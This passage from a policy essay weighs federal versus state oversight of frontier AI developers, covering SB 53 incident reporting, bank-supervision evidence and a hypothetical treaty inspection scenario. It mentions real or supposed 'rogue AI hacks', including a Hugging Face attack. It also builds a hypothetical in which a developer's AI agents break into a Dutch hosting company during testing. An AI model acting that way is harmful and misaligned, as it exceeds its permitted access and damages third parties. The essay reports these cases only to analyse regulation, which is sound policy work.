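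States learn from rules that fail. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considered that gap a mistake. Bullock argues that if Congress bans state rules too early, it loses the chance to learn from experience which ones help and which are a needless burden.

The third argument is that local officials will enforce the rules when federal ones do not. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI supports this, since he has taken stronger public action over the Hugging Face attack than any federal agency has. But the best statistical evidence, which comes from banking, suggests the opposite.

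### What bank supervision suggests

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a timetable set by law, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. The published version adds that state supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones.

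The timetable was fixed, so federal supervisors could not have looked tougher just because they chose to examine weaker banks. The evidence linking leniency to bank failures is weaker, since states differ in many other ways. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators also disputed some of the data and objected that two of the study's four authors worked for the Federal Reserve.

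The working paper said that industry influence could explain some of the differences, but the published version found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient with banks in the hope of getting a job there. It gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources.

Local economic conditions could matter in California too, because the state depends heavily on taxes from its technology industry. But California has so far been tougher on frontier developers than the federal government has, so the banking pattern may not repeat there. Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that inconsistent supervision can delay corrections and lead banks to make costly changes to how they operate, and this finding is more likely to apply to AI.

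### What overlap costs

Supporters of a single national rule worry most about conflicting requirements. Richard Pierce, a law professor, urged the Trump administration to preempt state rules to avoid "a chaotic combination of inconsistent rules", according to The Regulatory Review's reply to him, *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025). R Street's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* compares the danger to Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1981. The Cato Institute (2026) cites Arizona's penalties for long trains to argue that some subjects require one national rule.

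The Iowa and Arizona cases are a better argument against conflicting design standards than against SB 53's reporting duty. A train can't be two lengths at once, and a model could not easily satisfy two states that demanded incompatible safeguards, but a company can file the same incident report with two states.

Duplicate reports add little work for companies, since each can be a few sentences long, but they may cause more trouble for the officials who read them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that important reports would not be lost among many others. It also mentioned reporting fatigue. If three states forwarded separate accounts of one attack, a treaty organisation might count three attacks unless the accounts shared an incident number.

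Each extra copy of secret information also increases the risk of a leak. If four offices each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaked would be nearly 4 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not based on any record of leaks from state AI offices. The added risk is a reason to share short notices widely but leave the logs and model details with the company, where officials can read them.

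Contradictory official answers would be the most awkward problem for a treaty. Cal OES said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's wider definition would very probably have covered it. If both laws applied, Cal OES could tell a company that it had nothing to report while the federal office told it that its report was late. Both answers would be correct, but a country that wanted to embarrass the United States could quote whichever it preferred.

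To reduce such costs without merging the regulators, the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi recommended duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint rules in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). They were writing about federal agencies, which Congress and the President can make co-operate. The federal government would have to rely more on agreements to get states to co-operate.

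### An inspection in San Francisco

Suppose the illustrative treaty is in force and a developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. Its agents break into a hosting company in the Netherlands on Monday 1 March 2027, and the developer discovers this the same day. The incident meets California's definition, but the laws of New York and Illinois don't apply because the developer built and tested the model entirely in California.

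The developer reports the incident only to Cal OES, on Tuesday 16 March, the last day permitted. By then the United States has missed the treaty's 72-hour reporting deadline. Meanwhile, the Dutch government has complained to the treaty organisation. At 9 a.m. San Francisco time on Wednesday 17 March, the organisation gives notice that inspectors will arrive at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March. They want to inspect the developer's office, a declared site that holds the logs.

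The table compares four ways of organising the American side. The first two assume a new federal statute with a right of entry, as under the chemical scheme. The third assumes both that statute and a matching state law.

| Arrangement | Who receives the request | Who can compel the company | Where delay arises | Who answers for failure at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal body only | The federal body | The federal body, with a warrant | Federal staff know nothing until the notice arrives | The federal body |
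| Federal body with state reports copied to it | The federal body | The federal body, with a warrant | California's 15-day reporting deadline | The federal body, or Cal OES if it fails to send the copy |
| States acting under delegation | The federal body, which passes it to Cal OES | Cal OES under state law, with the federal body in reserve | The handover, and any decision to take the work back | Cal OES and the federal body, which may blame each other |
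| Independent states with a federal contact point | The State Department | No office, if the company refuses a routine visit | The search for an official with the power to act | No office clearly does |

In every case the United States answers to the other members of the treaty.

**Federal body only.** In this case, Congress has displaced SB 53's reporting rule and told developers to report to Washington. The developer has therefore reported to the wrong office and broken federal law. The federal body first hears of the attack from the treaty organisation, but it can still act quickly. On the chemical timetable, it would notify the company by 3 p.m. on Wednesday, wait four hours for consent and start seeking a warrant at about 7 p.m. That leaves Thursday and Friday to get the warrant before the weekend.

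The type of warrant required could be a problem. An administrative warrant is enough for routine chemical inspections. For a challenge inspection, which follows another country's accusation and is closer to this case, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant if the company withholds consent. A criminal warrant requires evidence of a crime, and the federal body might have only the Dutch complaint. An AI statute should expressly allow inspection of a declared site after an incident with only an administrative warrant.

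If there is a federal body and state reports are copied to it, Cal OES's portal sends it the developer's report on Tuesday, the day before the notice. The federal body gains less than a day, but it also has a written admission from the company, which would help persuade a judge if the statute did require a criminal warrant. The inspection then proceeds as it would with a federal body alone.

Copying does not help when the original report is late. The federal statute could require developers to report directly to Washington within 48 hours, while California kept its own rule. Under that requirement, the news would have arrived by 3 March, in time for the treaty's deadline on 4 March.

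**States acting under delegation.** The federal body has signed an agreement with California like those for nuclear materials, and California has passed a law allowing its officials to enter a developer's premises. The federal body forwards the notice to Cal OES, whose staff ask the company for consent and go to a state judge if it refuses. The staff are closer to the company and may know it well.

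If Cal OES has done nothing by Friday morning, the federal body has to decide whether to step in. Five days is too short for the kind of hearing the NRC normally holds before it takes back a state's powers. The AI agreement would have to let the federal body seek its own warrant at any time.

A state may cause the delay deliberately. In *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009), Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken describe how states that run federal programmes can use that role to resist federal policy. They see value in such dissent, and it may improve policy in a long argument over welfare or pollution. But when treaty inspectors are due within days, a governor who delays their visit in protest could put the country in breach.

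An arrangement of independent states with a federal contact point is the closest to what would happen if the United States joined the treaty under its present laws. The State Department would call the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which may share the developer's report but cannot make the company admit inspectors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, could subpoena the logs, but he probably would not have them by Monday, judging by his dispute with OpenAI. Police could use a search warrant for a criminal investigation but not for a treaty inspection.

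The visit therefore depends on the developer's consent. A company that wanted to repair its reputation might well agree. If it refused, the inspectors could not enter on Monday, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty even though the State Department, Cal OES and the developer had all obeyed American law.

A direct federal power to enter matters most in this example, and the federal body can have it whether or not SB 53 survives. California's copy of the report becomes more important if federal officials are unwilling to act. If they ignored the notice for political reasons, Bonta could still investigate the developer and ask a court to stop dangerous tests, but he could not admit the inspectors on behalf of the United States. A state regulator is therefore a better backup for public safety than for the treaty.
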